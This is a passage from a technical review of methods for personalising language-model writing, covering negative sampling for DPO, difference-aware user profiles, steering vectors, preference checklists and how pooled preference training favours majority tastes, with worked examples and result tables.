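| A / C | 0.12 | −0.5 | 0.62 | 0.075 |

GAP-DPO uses A as the preferred example and C as the rejected one, because A is clearly closer to her review and the model still favours C. A simpler version without the gate chooses A over D, the pair with the widest quality gap. DICE chooses C over D, a pair that differs in quality by only 0.05. CoPE would also reject D, but would use her own review as the preferred example.

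Adding the gate raised ROUGE-1 by only 0.0004 to 0.0132 across four writing tasks. Most of GAP-DPO's advantage therefore comes from choosing pairs by ROUGE.

### What each source teaches

Other people's reviews show how the woman differs from other people. Drafts show how she differs from the model, which includes everything that separates human reviewers in general from the model. For any feature of a review, the contrast with the model splits into two parts:

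$$\log\frac{p_{\text{target}}}{p_{\text{model}}} = \log\frac{p_{\text{target}}}{p_{\text{others}}} + \log\frac{p_{\text{others}}}{p_{\text{model}}}$$

Suppose 60% of her reviews open with the complaint, compared with 20% of other people's and 10% of the model's drafts. The log ratio of her rate to the model's is log 6 = 1.79. Of this, log 3 = 1.10 reflects her own habit, and log 2 = 0.69 reflects how much more often other people open with the complaint than the model does.

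If the task adapter reproduced the average reviewer perfectly, the last term would be zero and the adapter's drafts would teach the model the same thing as other people's reviews of the same product. The better the adapter, the smaller the difference between the two sources. If the adapter is poor, much of the training teaches the model to write more like people in general, which is useful and may well raise ROUGE but isn't personalisation.

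Drafts don't remove preference overlap, either. They follow the conventions of a product review, and the woman might have been happy to post some of them. But her own review of the same product follows most of the same conventions, so the upward and downward pushes are more likely to cancel than with a stranger's review of a tent.

Trainers can use both kinds of rejected example together. In *PersRM-R1*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to judge whether a text matches a person's style from one or a few examples. The rejected examples include texts by other authors, loosely related or off-topic machine-written texts, and machine-written imitations of the person. The imitations are meant to be the hardest to distinguish from the person's own writing. Labelling them as rejected assumes that current models can't yet imitate a personal style faithfully. As models improve,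 more of these imitations will match the person's style but still be labelled as rejected.

PersRM-R1 also creates extra positive examples by replacing up to six words in a person's text with synonyms. If "sturdy" is one of the woman's favourite words, a copy of her review that says "robust" instead would still count as an example of her style.

### A direct test on book reviews

Jin and colleagues compared the two sources on Amazon book reviews, using Llama 2 with seven billion parameters. They ran each preference method once with other users' reviews as negatives and once with machine-written ones. Besides ROUGE, they reported METEOR, a score that also counts matching stems and synonyms and gives more weight to how much of the real text the model recovers:

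| Method | ROUGE-1, others' reviews | ROUGE-1, generated | METEOR, others' reviews | METEOR, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.3597 | 0.3320 | 0.3233 | 0.3137 |
| CoPE's sampling | 0.3333 | 0.3412 | 0.2731 | 0.3106 |
| DICE | 0.3023 | 0.3394 | 0.2448 | 0.2419 |
| GAP-DPO without the gate | 0.3770 | 0.3829 | 0.3394 | 0.3011 |
| GAP-DPO | 0.3748 | 0.3856 | 0.3438 | 0.2987 |

The task adapter scored 0.3079 on ROUGE-1 and OPPU scored 0.3654, neither of them using negatives.

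On ROUGE-1, the better source of rejected responses depends on the method. Plain DPO scored 0.028 higher with other people's reviews, while DICE scored 0.037 higher with generated text. With other people's reviews, DICE scored below the task adapter. A likely reason is that DICE's preferred responses are machine-written. If the rejected response is a real review, the model learns to prefer machine-written text to human text, which is the opposite of what a user who wants her own style needs. In plain DPO, the preferred response is the user's real review, so when the rejected response is another person's review, both are human-written and the model doesn't learn a general preference for either kind of text.

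This can't be the whole explanation, because CoPE also uses the user's real text as the preferred example, yet its ROUGE-1 was slightly higher with generated rejected examples. Jin and colleagues don't say how they fitted other people's reviews into methods designed to choose among drafts, or whether those reviews were of the same book. If the reviews were of other books, training could lower the loss just by making the model stay on the subject.

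The better choice of rejected example depended on the score as well as the method. Machine-written text gave higher ROUGE-1 scores for four of the five methods, but other people's reviews gave higher METEOR scores for four of the five. For GAP-DPO, using other people's reviews instead of machine-written text raised METEOR by 0.045 and lowered ROUGE-1 by only 0.011. GAP-DPO selects its training pairs by ROUGE, so a higher ROUGE score partly reflects learning to raise ROUGE. METEOR is therefore the fairer score for GAP-DPO, though it also measures overlap in wording rather than individuality.

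The OPPU figure is also uncertain. In their main results on the same book reviews, Jin and colleagues give OPPU a ROUGE-1 of 0.3386 instead of 0.3654, though every other method's score with generated negatives is the same in both places. They don't explain the difference. Plain DPO with other people's reviews beats OPPU only if the lower figure is right. GAP-DPO's lead over OPPU is 0.047 with the lower figure and 0.020 with the higher one.

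The test covers one dataset and has no error ranges. It also uses one model trained for all users, with examples from each user's history in the prompt. If the rejected examples come from the same group of users, one user's preferred review can be another's rejected one, and both pairs change the same weights. The results are therefore weak evidence about methods like C-BPO, which train a separate adapter for each user.

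### Why CoPE does well in one paper and badly in another

CoPE is the strongest baseline in the tests by Ma and colleagues, but Jin and colleagues report that it often does worse than the task adapter it started from. The main reason is that they used only CoPE's way of sampling negatives in their main comparison and left out per-user training because it takes too much compute.

Without a user's own model, CoPE's implicit reward can't identify the draft least like that user's writing. Training then pushes the shared model away from its own drafts, most of which were on topic and competently written. In one extreme case, the CoPE-trained model wrote about music editing when the real abstract was about reinforcement learning for robots. Plain DPO with generated negatives had a similar problem, scoring 0.249 on abstracts compared with 0.367 for the task adapter.

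Jin and colleagues also ran a version with per-user training. The ROUGE-1 scores were:

| Task | OPPU | CoPE, shared model | CoPE, per user | GAP-DPO, shared model | GAP-DPO, per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper abstract | 0.375 | 0.236 | 0.370 | 0.448 | 0.391 |
| Product review | 0.460 | 0.392 | 0.420 | 0.499 | 0.482 |
| News headline | 0.227 | 0.112 | 0.200 | 0.264 | 0.242 |

Per-user training recovered most of CoPE's loss on abstracts and headlines, but CoPE still scored below OPPU on all three tasks. The training settings may account for some of the remaining gap. In the main comparison, Jin and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for five passes, while Bu and colleagues used a tenth of that rate for one or two passes. Jin and colleagues also say they used only CoPE's sampling strategy, which would leave out contrastive decoding.

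Ma and colleagues report the same scores for CoPE, OPPU and the task adapter, to three decimals, as Bu and colleagues' paper. Ma and colleagues probably copied these scores rather than measuring them again, so their results for CoPE come from settings that CoPE's developers chose.

These matching figures allow a comparison of the two sources with per-user adapters, though only a rough one, because CoPE's DPO stage started from OPPU's adapters while BCO and C-BPO started from the task adapter. Without contrastive decoding, CoPE's DPO stage beat plain BCO on ROUGE-1 by 0.013 on abstracts and 0.006 on headlines, and trailed C-BPO by 0.012 on both. Machine-written negatives therefore did better than other people's text only when the latter was used without a correction.

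GAP-DPO scored best with the shared model, the reverse of CoPE's pattern. Jin and colleagues suggest that one person's data are too few and too noisy for per-user preference training. If they are right, machine-written negatives don't remove the need for other users' data. GAP-DPO takes its negatives from the model, but its best results still depend on pooling pairs from all 50 users in the test.

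## Describing how a user differs without training against other users

Several methods compare users without training the model to avoid anyone's text. They pass on the result as a written description, a vector or a set of weights.

### Written descriptions of difference

*Measuring What Makes You Unique* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced Difference-aware Personalization Learning (DPL), which requires no training. For the woman with the kettle, DPL first retrieves eight relevant reviews from her history. Suppose one is of a saucepan. DPL groups everyone who reviewed that saucepan into five clusters by how similar their reviews are, and picks the most central reviewer from each of the four clusters she isn't in. A language model compares her review with those four reviewers' and describes how hers differs in writing style, emotional tone and the way she develops her points. After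 repeating this for all eight reviews, the model condenses the comparisons and her own reviews into a profile, which goes into the prompt for the kettle review.

Since all five reviews are of the same saucepan, differences in topic mostly drop out, unlike with C-BPO's random negatives.

Qiu and colleagues didn't run DPL without the other users, but one of their baselines comes close. It summarises the same kind of retrieved history and sees nobody else's reviews. Another baseline adds a single review of the same product by a random person. The ROUGE-1 scores on Amazon reviews, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, were:

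| Reviews of | Own history only | One random reviewer added | DPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films and TV | 0.284 | 0.287 | 0.294 |
| CDs and vinyl | 0.296 | 0.299 | 0.307 |
| Books | 0.318 | 0.326 | 0.332 |

Comparing the user with others seems to add 0.010 to 0.014. Some of that gain may come from the extra rounds of analysis that DPL runs on the user's own reviews. A language model that judged each draft against the real book review scored the two methods almost equally, with 0.630 for DPL and 0.628 for the own-history summary on a scale from 0 to 1.

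The choice of comparison users hardly affected DPL's results. On books, it scored 0.330 with either random reviewers of the same product or the least similar reviewers, and both results are within the variation between runs. Removing the three fixed headings (writing, emotion and content) lowered the score more, to 0.324. C-BPO, by contrast, gained most from far users, but its far texts were probably about different subjects.

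DPL also improved results more for users whose reviews were far from the average. However, Qiu and colleagues measured this against a model with no personal information, so the users' own histories could explain the larger gain.

The method fails when nobody else has written about the same things. Every test user had at least eight past items that at least four other people had also reviewed. But the test users had only 35 to 41 past reviews on average, much closer to the woman's 30 than to the hundreds in most of the experiments with negatives.

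DPL limits the damage from false negatives well. If all five reviewers are brief, there is no difference to write down, and the model's weights don't change. A person can also read the profile and correct it. However, descriptions tend to lose the size of a difference. The punning journalist writes short headlines only slightly less often than everyone else, but a profile might say that he "prefers longer headlines".

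### Letting the model choose what to compare

Three fixed headings can miss differences such as how soon a reviewer mentions a fault. *Unveiling Inference Scaling for Difference-Aware User Modeling in LLM Personalization* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a reasoning model that chooses and defines its own dimensions of difference and looks for the causes behind them. A second pass discards differences that seem invalid. The method, DRP, otherwise follows DPL.

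The reported gain of up to 23% in BLEU, another score for overlapping word sequences, comes from comparing DRP using a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model (6.95 on books) with DPL using an ordinary 14-billion-parameter model (5.65). With that same ordinary model, DRP scored 6.20, and switching to a reasoning model of the same size raised its score only to 6.28. So at that size, most of the improvement came from the freedom to choose dimensions, the second pass, or both.

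The ordinary model did better than the reasoning model of the same size in 19 of Chen and colleagues' 32 comparisons, although they say that reasoning models did better in most cases. Small reasoning models did worse than DPL, scoring 4.87 BLEU at 1.5 billion parameters and 5.24 at seven billion.

No ablation tests DRP without the other users. Extractors that found more distinct, valid differences got higher BLEU scores, but a more capable model could improve both the extraction and the scores. The second pass should reduce invented differences, though by default the same model checks its own output.

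### Differences between embeddings

*Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization* replaces the written comparison with subtraction. Its method, DEP, turns the user's review of a product and $m$ other people's reviews of it into embeddings, then computes

$$e_{\text{diff}} = e_{\text{user}} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} e_j$$

Suppose an embedding had two numbers, one for subject and one for bluntness. If the woman's saucepan review is (0.9, 0.7) and the others average (0.9, 0.2), subtracting gives (0, 0.5), which removes the subject and keeps the difference in bluntness. This comparison makes better use of BGE-M3 than picking near and far users from the whole collection. Real embeddings don't separate subject and bluntness so neatly, and the difference will also include which features of the saucepan she happened to mention.

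A small network called a sparse autoencoder compresses both $e_{\text{user}}$ and $e_{\text{diff}}$. Another network converts the compressed versions into *soft prompts*, vectors that go into the prompt in place of word embeddings. Training adjusts only the small networks, not the language model, so that the model better predicts what users wrote.

The ablation tests each embedding separately, with the text of the past reviews also in the prompt. The METEOR scores were:

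| Embeddings supplied | Books | Films and TV | CDs and vinyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| User only | 0.311 | 0.233 | 0.227 |
| Difference only | 0.278 | 0.213 | 0.211 |
| Both | 0.316 | 0.238 | 0.236 |

Adding the difference to the user's own embedding raised scores by 0.005 to 0.010. DEP beat DPL by 0.070 on books with a model of the same size, so the comparison between users explains little of that lead. Adding the difference helped more when the prompt left out the text of the reviews, raising the books score from 0.172 to 0.223.

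Even these gains may not come from how the user differs from others. Subtracting $e_{\text{diff}}$ from $e_{\text{user}}$ gives the other reviewers' average, so the two embeddings together hold the same information as her review and that average. The model may instead benefit from knowing what people in general wrote about her past purchases.

DEP uses no negative examples, so it avoids the problem of false negatives. If a user writes like the others, the difference vector is close to zero, and training determines how much weight the model gives it. However, people can't read the vector to check it, and DEP, like DPL, needs products that several people have reviewed.

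### Steering vectors

GLASS, the steering method of Chen and colleagues, also leaves the weights alone. It adds two vectors to the model's internal activations as it writes. The global vector is an average over the user's own past texts and involves nobody else. The local vector comes from a comparison, and GLASS builds one for each group of similar prompts in her history:

1. Set aside one of her past reviews as a target, and find the examples from her history that best help the model reproduce it.
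2. Give the model random texts by other users as examples instead, and have it write its own review of the target product.
3. Record the model's average activations on her real review, after her own examples, and on the machine-written review, after the other users' examples.
4. Subtract the second from the first, and average the result over several targets.

GLASS drops a target unless her examples produced a draft closer to the real review than the other users' examples did. This is a sensible guard against false negatives, because if strangers' texts help as much as hers, there is little that is specific to her to extract. However, the test favours her examples, because the model has her global vector when it drafts from them but not when it drafts from the others'.

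The contrast also includes the general difference between human and machine writing, as it does with machine-written rejected drafts, so the vector would point towards human text even if the other users wrote exactly as she does.

Removing GLASS's local vector lowered ROUGE-1 from 0.187 to 0.177 on headlines and from 0.488 to 0.467 on paper titles. Removing the global vector instead, which is built from the user's own text, lowered the scores to 0.162 and 0.445, so the global vector contributed at least twice as much. With only the local vector, GLASS scored below StyleVector (0.173 and 0.451), an earlier method that contrasts a user's text with non-personalised text rather than with other users' text.

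In another test, which used reviews, Chen and colleagues built the local vector from the user's side alone, and ROUGE fell substantially. This shows that the vector needs something to be subtracted, but not that what is subtracted has to come from other users.

GLASS comes closest of these methods to pushing a model away from other people, since its vector points away from text modelled on theirs. A habit that is equally common in the user's text and in that modelled text cancels out. For the punster, the difference in how often headlines are short is only 0.85 − 0.95 = −0.10, and the push against brevity doesn't grow with further training, as it can under BCO. The vector's strength still has to be chosen carefully, because too strong a vector can sharply lower ROUGE.

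The method takes about 30 seconds and less than 0.01 megabytes per user, compared with 140 seconds and 18 megabytes for a per-user adapter. But GPT-5, used as a judge, gave the method's output an average of only 1.6 out of 5 for distinctiveness, compared with 1.5 for OPPU.

### Checklists for one user and one query

*P-CHECK* (Seo and Lee, 2026) compares users to predict which of several responses a user would prefer. It writes a checklist for that user and query, and a language model then scores each response against the checklist.

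P-Check needs a history of choices between responses, which the woman with the kettle doesn't have. Suppose she has now chosen between several pairs of drafts. Seo and Lee prepare the training data as follows:

1. A language model summarises each user's past choices as a description of her preferences.
2. For a further query, the model sees one response she chose and one she rejected, and writes criteria that the first meets and the second fails.
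3. P-Check sorts the training users into ten clusters by their descriptions and draws candidates from the cluster farthest from hers.
4. It embeds each candidate's description together with the query, and keeps the three users most distant from her.
5. A language model writes a response to the same query for each of those three users, based on their descriptions.

The fourth step matters because people who disagree about politics may want the same thing from a kettle review. The fifth step avoids the mismatch between kettles and tents because every response answers her query.

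P-Check then weights the criteria and trains a three-billion-parameter model to write the weighted checklist from her description and the query alone. Once trained, that model needs no data from other users to judge a new response.

### The saliency formula

The weight depends on how well a criterion separates the response she chose, $y^+$, from a pool of four others, $Y^-$: the one she really rejected and the three generated ones. A language model gives each response a score from 1 to 10 on each criterion. Let $s(y)$ be a response's total, $s(Y^-)$ the average total for the pool, and $s_{-k}$ the same totals without criterion $k$. Then, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

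$$\text{Saliency}(c_k) = \frac{s_{-k}(Y^-)}{s_{-k}(y^+)} - \frac{s(Y^-)}{s(y^+)}$$

The ratio measures how close the pool comes to the chosen response. If it rises when P-Check removes a criterion, that criterion was helping to distinguish the chosen response from the pool.

Suppose the checklist for the kettle review has four criteria. The chosen draft scores 35 in total and the pool averages 20, a ratio of 0.571:

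| Criterion | Chosen draft | Pool average | Ratio without it | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with the complaint | 9 | 2 | 18/26 = 0.692 | 0.121 |
| No exclamation marks | 9 | 3 | 17/26 = 0.654 | 0.082 |
| Says how long she has owned it | 8 | 6 | 14/27 = 0.519 | −0.053 |
| Names the product | 9 | 9 | 11/26 = 0.423 | −0.148 |

P-Check sets negative values to zero and rescales the rest to add up to one, so the first two criteria get weights of 0.59 and 0.41. Roughly, it then labels the criteria that make up the first 40% of the weight "Essential", those up to 90% "Important", and the rest "Optional". These labels count as 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3 in the final score.

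Naming the product gets no weight, which is right because everyone does it. The third criterion separates her draft from the others, by 8 to 6, but its saliency is negative. Saliency is positive only when the pool's score on a criterion, divided by the chosen response's score, is below the same ratio for the whole checklist. A useful criterion can therefore lose its weight because other criteria separate the responses better, and if all of them separate the responses equally well, every saliency is zero.

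### Why the generated responses only weight criteria

In P-Check, every criterion has to come from a choice the user made. Seo and Lee don't let the generated responses suggest new criteria, because no user has rejected those responses. Suppose a response written for a distant user mentions the kettle's colour and the woman's chosen draft doesn't. A model asked to explain the difference might add "does not mention colour" to her checklist, although she has never objected to colour.

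A false negative can still distort the weights. Suppose one of the four responses in the pool also opens with the complaint and scores 10 on that criterion instead of 2. The pool average rises from 2 to 4, and the criterion's saliency falls from 0.121 to 0.064, below the saliency of avoiding exclamation marks. P-Check would then give too little weight to a habit she cares about.

But it would not penalise the habit, because the saliency can't go below zero and even an optional criterion adds to a response's score. This limits the harm more firmly than C-BPO's correction does, since C-BPO still lowers the probability of whole texts she might have liked. The remaining risk is that the original criteria may be wrong, since they are a language model's guesses at why she preferred one response to another. Seo and Lee keep only checklists that lead a judge to pick the response she chose, which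 removes some bad guesses but not all.

### What the contrast between users adds

Seo and Lee trained P-Check on PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics, and tested it on new users from there and from two other sources. Chatbot Arena contains blind comparisons between chatbots. BESPOKE has users' chat and search histories, with detailed ratings of responses. The percentages of pairs predicted correctly, with an eight-billion-parameter judge, were:

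| Method | PRISM | Chatbot Arena | BESPOKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without a checklist | 52.80 | 53.56 | 55.46 |
| Best other method | 62.74 | 58.83 | 61.35 |
| P-Check without saliency | 59.98 | 58.46 | 66.68 |
| P-Check without other users | 63.46 | 59.56 | 72.23 |
| Full P-Check | 65.11 | 61.56 | 75.48 |

Guessing would get 50%. The average gain over the unaided judge, across two judge sizes, is about ten percentage points. (Seo and Lee's figure of 19.61% is a relative increase.)

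Contrasting the user with other users, the last step in the table, adds 1.65, 2.00 and 3.25 points on the three datasets. On PRISM and BESPOKE, weighting the criteria against the single response the user actually rejected gave a larger gain. The confidence intervals with and without other users overlap on all three datasets, though the score rises on each.

Adding the distant users also enlarges the pool from one response to four, which should make the weights steadier no matter who the responses are for. A fairer comparison would have added three responses written for random users or for no particular user. The ablation is therefore modest evidence that contrast between users helps, and weaker evidence that the users need to be distant.

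Some of the accuracy may come from judging general quality rather than from knowing the user. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of good responses meant to differ only in how well they met one user's needs. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly up to 75.94% of the time without any information about the user. The researchers attribute such results to overlap between personal criteria and general quality. The PRISM and Chatbot Arena tests reduce this problem by selecting queries on which general-purpose judges disagree. Seo and Lee describe no such filter for BESPOKE, where P-Check gained most. Giving each user another user's checklist would show how much of the gain is personal.

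P-Check can also guide writing. When it picked the best of ten drafts on BESPOKE, ROUGE-L rose from 7.9 to 9.4 out of 100. Using it to label pairs for DPO raised the score to 9.9. Both responses in each pair came from the model being trained, so DPO didn't train the model against another user's text. P-Check's accuracy also fell less than that of other methods for users with few past choices.

P-Check fails when a description of someone's general taste doesn't suit the query. One user who usually liked factual answers about social issues asked, "Do you think animals go to heaven or hell?" P-Check generated criteria about scientific consensus and evidence, and ranked a neutral refusal above the warm answer the user had chosen. Seo and Lee also note that tone and pacing are hard to express as checklist items, which is a serious limitation for a method meant to capture how someone writes.

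A later method makes checklists from a user's past writing, so the woman could use it with her 30 reviews. In *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) keep a criterion only if a set share of the user's sampled past texts satisfy it, and they suggest a share as high as 100%. If only 60% of her reviews open with the complaint, a 100% threshold would discard one of her clearest habits.

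The method, PARL, then trains the checklist writer to find criteria on which the user's real text beats other systems' imitations of her writing. These imitations serve as negatives and influence which criteria it proposes, which P-Check's rule forbids. Even if the user would have been happy with an imitation, training rewards the checklist writer for finding fault with it, and only the check against her past texts limits what that fault can be.

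## How joint training favours majority preferences

A model trained on everybody's preferences may learn what most people like and produce that for the target user, even when she likes something else. Using other people's reviews as negatives carries the opposite risk, because it can push the model away from what she has in common with them.

### One reward for users who disagree

Suppose the online shop asks its customers to choose between two drafts of a kettle review. Draft A is chatty, and draft B opens with the complaint. Eighty percent of customers prefer A, with a reward gap of 1. The other twenty percent, including the woman with the kettle, prefer B, with a gap of 2.

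Under the Bradley–Terry model, a customer in the majority picks A with probability σ(1) = 0.731, and a customer in the minority picks it with probability σ(−2) = 0.119. If the shop pools all the choices, A wins 61% of them:

$$0.8 \times 0.731 + 0.2 \times 0.119 = 0.609$$

A single reward model can fit this only with a gap of log(0.609/0.391) = 0.44 in favour of A. This is less than half the majority's true gap and has the wrong sign for the minority. More comparisons from the same customers would only make the estimate of 0.44 more precise.

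With DPO and $\beta$ at 0.1, a gap of 0.44 in implicit reward raises the log-odds of A over B by 4.4, which multiplies the odds by about 83. If the reference model gave the two drafts equal probability, the trained model would favour A by 99% to 1%. The woman would almost always get the chatty draft, although a fifth of the customers share her taste and feel more strongly about it than the majority do about theirs.

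### DPO and the Borda count

With more than two responses, the result also depends on which ones the annotators see. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that DPO on unlimited pooled data ranks responses by their normalised *Borda count*, a score from voting theory. For a response $y$, this is the probability that a random user prefers $y$ to an alternative $y'$ drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of responses in the dataset:

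$$\text{NBC}(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

The proof looks at the point where the DPO loss is lowest. There, every response satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y) - r_\theta(x,y')\big)\big] = \text{NBC}(y \mid x)$$

The left side rises with the implicit reward of $y$, so a response with a higher Borda count must also have a higher implicit reward. If all users have the same rewards, this gives the correct ranking. If they differ, it may not, as one of Shirali and colleagues' examples shows. It has two equally common types of user:

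| Response | Reward for type 1 | Reward for type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

The second response has the highest average reward. DPO ranks it above the first when the third response makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but reverses that order at 4%, even though users' preferences are the same. The first two responses nearly tie when users compare them directly, because each type of user almost always picks its favourite. Comparisons with the third response therefore decide the order, and the first response beats the third 57% of the time, while the second beats it 52% of the time.

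This also happens with preferences estimated from real surveys. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for groups of respondents on 1,519 questions from the Pew Research Center. Changing how often each answer appeared as an alternative could alter the Borda ranking on 306 of the questions and the top answer on 136.

Pooling can favour an option that isn't a majority's favourite, such as a compromise that few users care for. Suppose a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. In Shirali and colleagues' version of this case, short and long summaries have a higher average reward than medium ones, but medium ones have the highest Borda count, by 50.2% to 49.9%, so pooling favours them.

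### Why anonymous choices hide the average

A single model could aim for the highest average reward, which takes account of how strongly people feel. Shirali and colleagues show that a weighted average is essentially the only way of combining users' rewards that comparison data can support. A user's choices reveal only the gaps between her rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would leave her choices unchanged but could change which user is worst off. Comparison data therefore can't determine whom a rule such as "help the worst-off user most" should favour.

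But even the average can't be recovered if the data don't record who made each choice. Suppose the minority's gap is 5 instead of 2. The average gap is then 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so B is the better draft on average. Yet A wins 58.6% of comparisons, because a customer who strongly dislikes A can at most pick B every time.

If every customer in another shop preferred A with a gap of 0.35, A would win 58.6% of comparisons there too. No amount of anonymous data could distinguish the two shops, although B is better on average in the first and A in the second. An appendix to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* describes a similar case as a tyranny of the majority. In that case, DPO favours a response that 90% of users slightly prefer but the other 10% find offensive.

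Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this can reduce average utility. They give each response a utility between 0 and 1 for each user. Suppose users pick a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons. If each user supplies only one comparison, then every training method has some population for which it achieves at most about 40% of the best possible average utility. This is a worst case, and typical losses may be much smaller. RLHF and DPO can do far worse when training must also keep the model close to its reference model.

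### Linking choices to the same user

Pairs of choices from the same person can reveal whether customers' preferences differ, which anonymous choices can't. In the original example, two random customers disagree about the drafts 47.6% of the time, while a customer who answers the same question twice contradicts herself 35.7% of the time on average. If every customer had the same gap of 0.44, both figures would be 47.6%.

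Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that the difference between these two rates measures lasting disagreement. They score a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, then average each user's scores over many hypothetical repeats. The variance of these averages between users is exactly twice the difference between the rates, or 0.24 in this example.

Shirali and colleagues correct DPO by using pairs of comparisons from the same person to estimate how much the reward gap varies between users. They then adjust DPO's predicted choice probabilities accordingly. In a simulation with three types of user, plain DPO favoured responses in the middle, while the corrected version moved towards those with the highest average reward. The correction is approximate, and it worked better when made stronger than the theory recommends.

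Recovering the average exactly takes more repeats. Aiyer and Shao (2026) show in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that the number needed per user grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility to be detected.

If a user picks A with probability $p$, the probability of any sequence of $d$ answers is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $d$. Even with unlimited users, the data therefore determine only the population averages of $p, p^2, \ldots, p^d$. The reward gap, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, isn't a polynomial, so two populations can match on all $d$ averages and still differ in which response is better overall. Any fixed number of answers per user therefore leaves some small differences undecidable.

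One of Aiyer and Shao's algorithms randomly varies the number of repeats, and in simulations it averaged only 1 to 2.24 per user. In the theory, repeated answers are independent, but real people may remember their first answer. Repeats are also scarce. An early Chatbot Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

If every type of user labels every pair of responses, a trainer can recover the average reward by using only the pairs on which all types agree. This works because the odds that all types choose A rather than all choosing B are $e$ raised to the sum of their reward gaps. But it discards every other pair, and Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the model directly and recovers the average must also discard them. If five types each chose at random, they would agree on only 6% of pairs.

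In a test with Llama-3-8B and three simulated types, this loss raised agreement with the average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%. But Shirali and colleagues redrew the simulated answers until all three types agreed, so the test didn't account for the data lost by throwing pairs away.

Even the true average would do little for the woman with the kettle. In the original example, the true average gap is 0.40 in favour of A, almost the same as the 0.44 that pooling gives. Linked choices help her only if the trainer uses them to learn her own preferences, for instance with a user-specific reward model.

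### Group preference collapse

A jointly trained model can come to favour popular tastes even when it is given the user's identity. In *PrefMoE*, Lyu, Zhang and van de Weijer (2026) call this *group preference collapse*. They studied models that answer questions about pictures, such as whether a particular user would enjoy the activity in a photo. Their dataset records the tastes of 50 people in entertainment, fashion, lifestyle, shopping and travel, and includes 750 test questions about them.

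Suppose a user likes climbing, as do three of the 50 people, while nine like yoga. If the model wrongly answers that she would like yoga, it makes a collapse error, because yoga is more popular than her own preference. If it wrongly attributes a hobby that only two people like, it makes an ordinary error. Let $\mathcal{O}$ be the set of yes/no questions about things the user doesn't like, and let $\hat{y}_i$ be 1 if the model answers that she does. The collapse rate is

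$$\text{Collapse} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{O}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{O}} \hat{y}_i\,\mathbb{1}\big[\text{pop}(p_i) > \text{pop}(p_i^\star)\big]$$

Here $p_i$ is the preference in the question, $p_i^\star$ is one of her real preferences in the same area, and pop counts the people who share a preference. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, were:

| Method | Preference accuracy | Collapse |
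|---|---|---|
| No training, preferences in the prompt | 33.87% | 62.28% |
| Full fine-tuning, preferences in the prompt | 44.13% | 34.25% |
| PrefMoE, user's identity only | 67.33% | 12.33% |

The first two models collapsed even though their prompts described the user's preferences. PrefMoE receives only an identifier, which it uses to look up what it learned about that user in training. The published rates imply about 219 questions in $\mathcal{O}$, so collapse errors fell from roughly 75 with full fine-tuning to 27 with PrefMoE.

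These figures don't show that joint training causes collapse, because the untrained model had the highest rate and fine-tuning on all 50 users nearly halved it. A model that answers yes too readily will also score badly on this measure, even if popularity doesn't influence its answers.

The measure can still distinguish models with similar accuracy. Two other personalised models, TG-LLaVA and LOVA3, had overall accuracies of 54.1% and 53.3% but collapse rates of 23.3% and 42.9%.

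Accuracy on rare preferences is more direct evidence of how well a method serves minorities. Full fine-tuning was 28% accurate on preferences shared by at most four people and 50% accurate on those shared by at least nine. PrefMoE raised these figures to 53% and 73%, which narrowed the gap only from 22 points to 20.

### What each part of PrefMoE adds

PrefMoE represents user $i$'s preferences in each area $f$ as the sum of a shared prototype and a personal residual:

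$$z_{i,f} = \bar{z}_f + \Delta_{i,f}$$

The prototype is an average over the training users, and the residual is what sets one user apart. Three additions to training protect the residuals:

- One gives more weight to rare preferences.
- Another creates imaginary users by recombining real users' tastes.
- A third discourages the residuals from duplicating each other or the prototype.

The model also learns separate profile vectors from each user's photos and written description. For each question, a router decides how much weight to give the adapters for the profile and for each area of preference. Lyu and colleagues added these parts one at a time:

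| Version | Preference accuracy | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Basic user vector | 41.20% | 60.27% |
| + profile vectors | 57.00% | 33.33% |
| + extra weight for rare preferences | 61.33% | 32.88% |
| + imaginary users | 62.53% | 22.83% |
| + less duplication between residuals | 64.67% | 14.57% |
| + router | 67.33% | 12.33% |

The largest improvement came from the profile vectors, which describe who the user is rather than what she likes. Giving rare preferences more weight raised accuracy by 4.3 points but barely changed collapse. The imaginary users and the reduced duplication together lowered collapse by 18 points. Separating shared and personal preferences therefore seems to help, but it accounts for only part of PrefMoE's lead. The order of the additions may also affect how much each one appears to contribute.

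The test used the same 50 people as the training, so it can't show how PrefMoE would work for a new user. It also relied on fixed lists of tastes and short answers, and a preference for starting a review with the complaint may be harder to capture than a liking for yoga.

### Accuracy for minority and majority users

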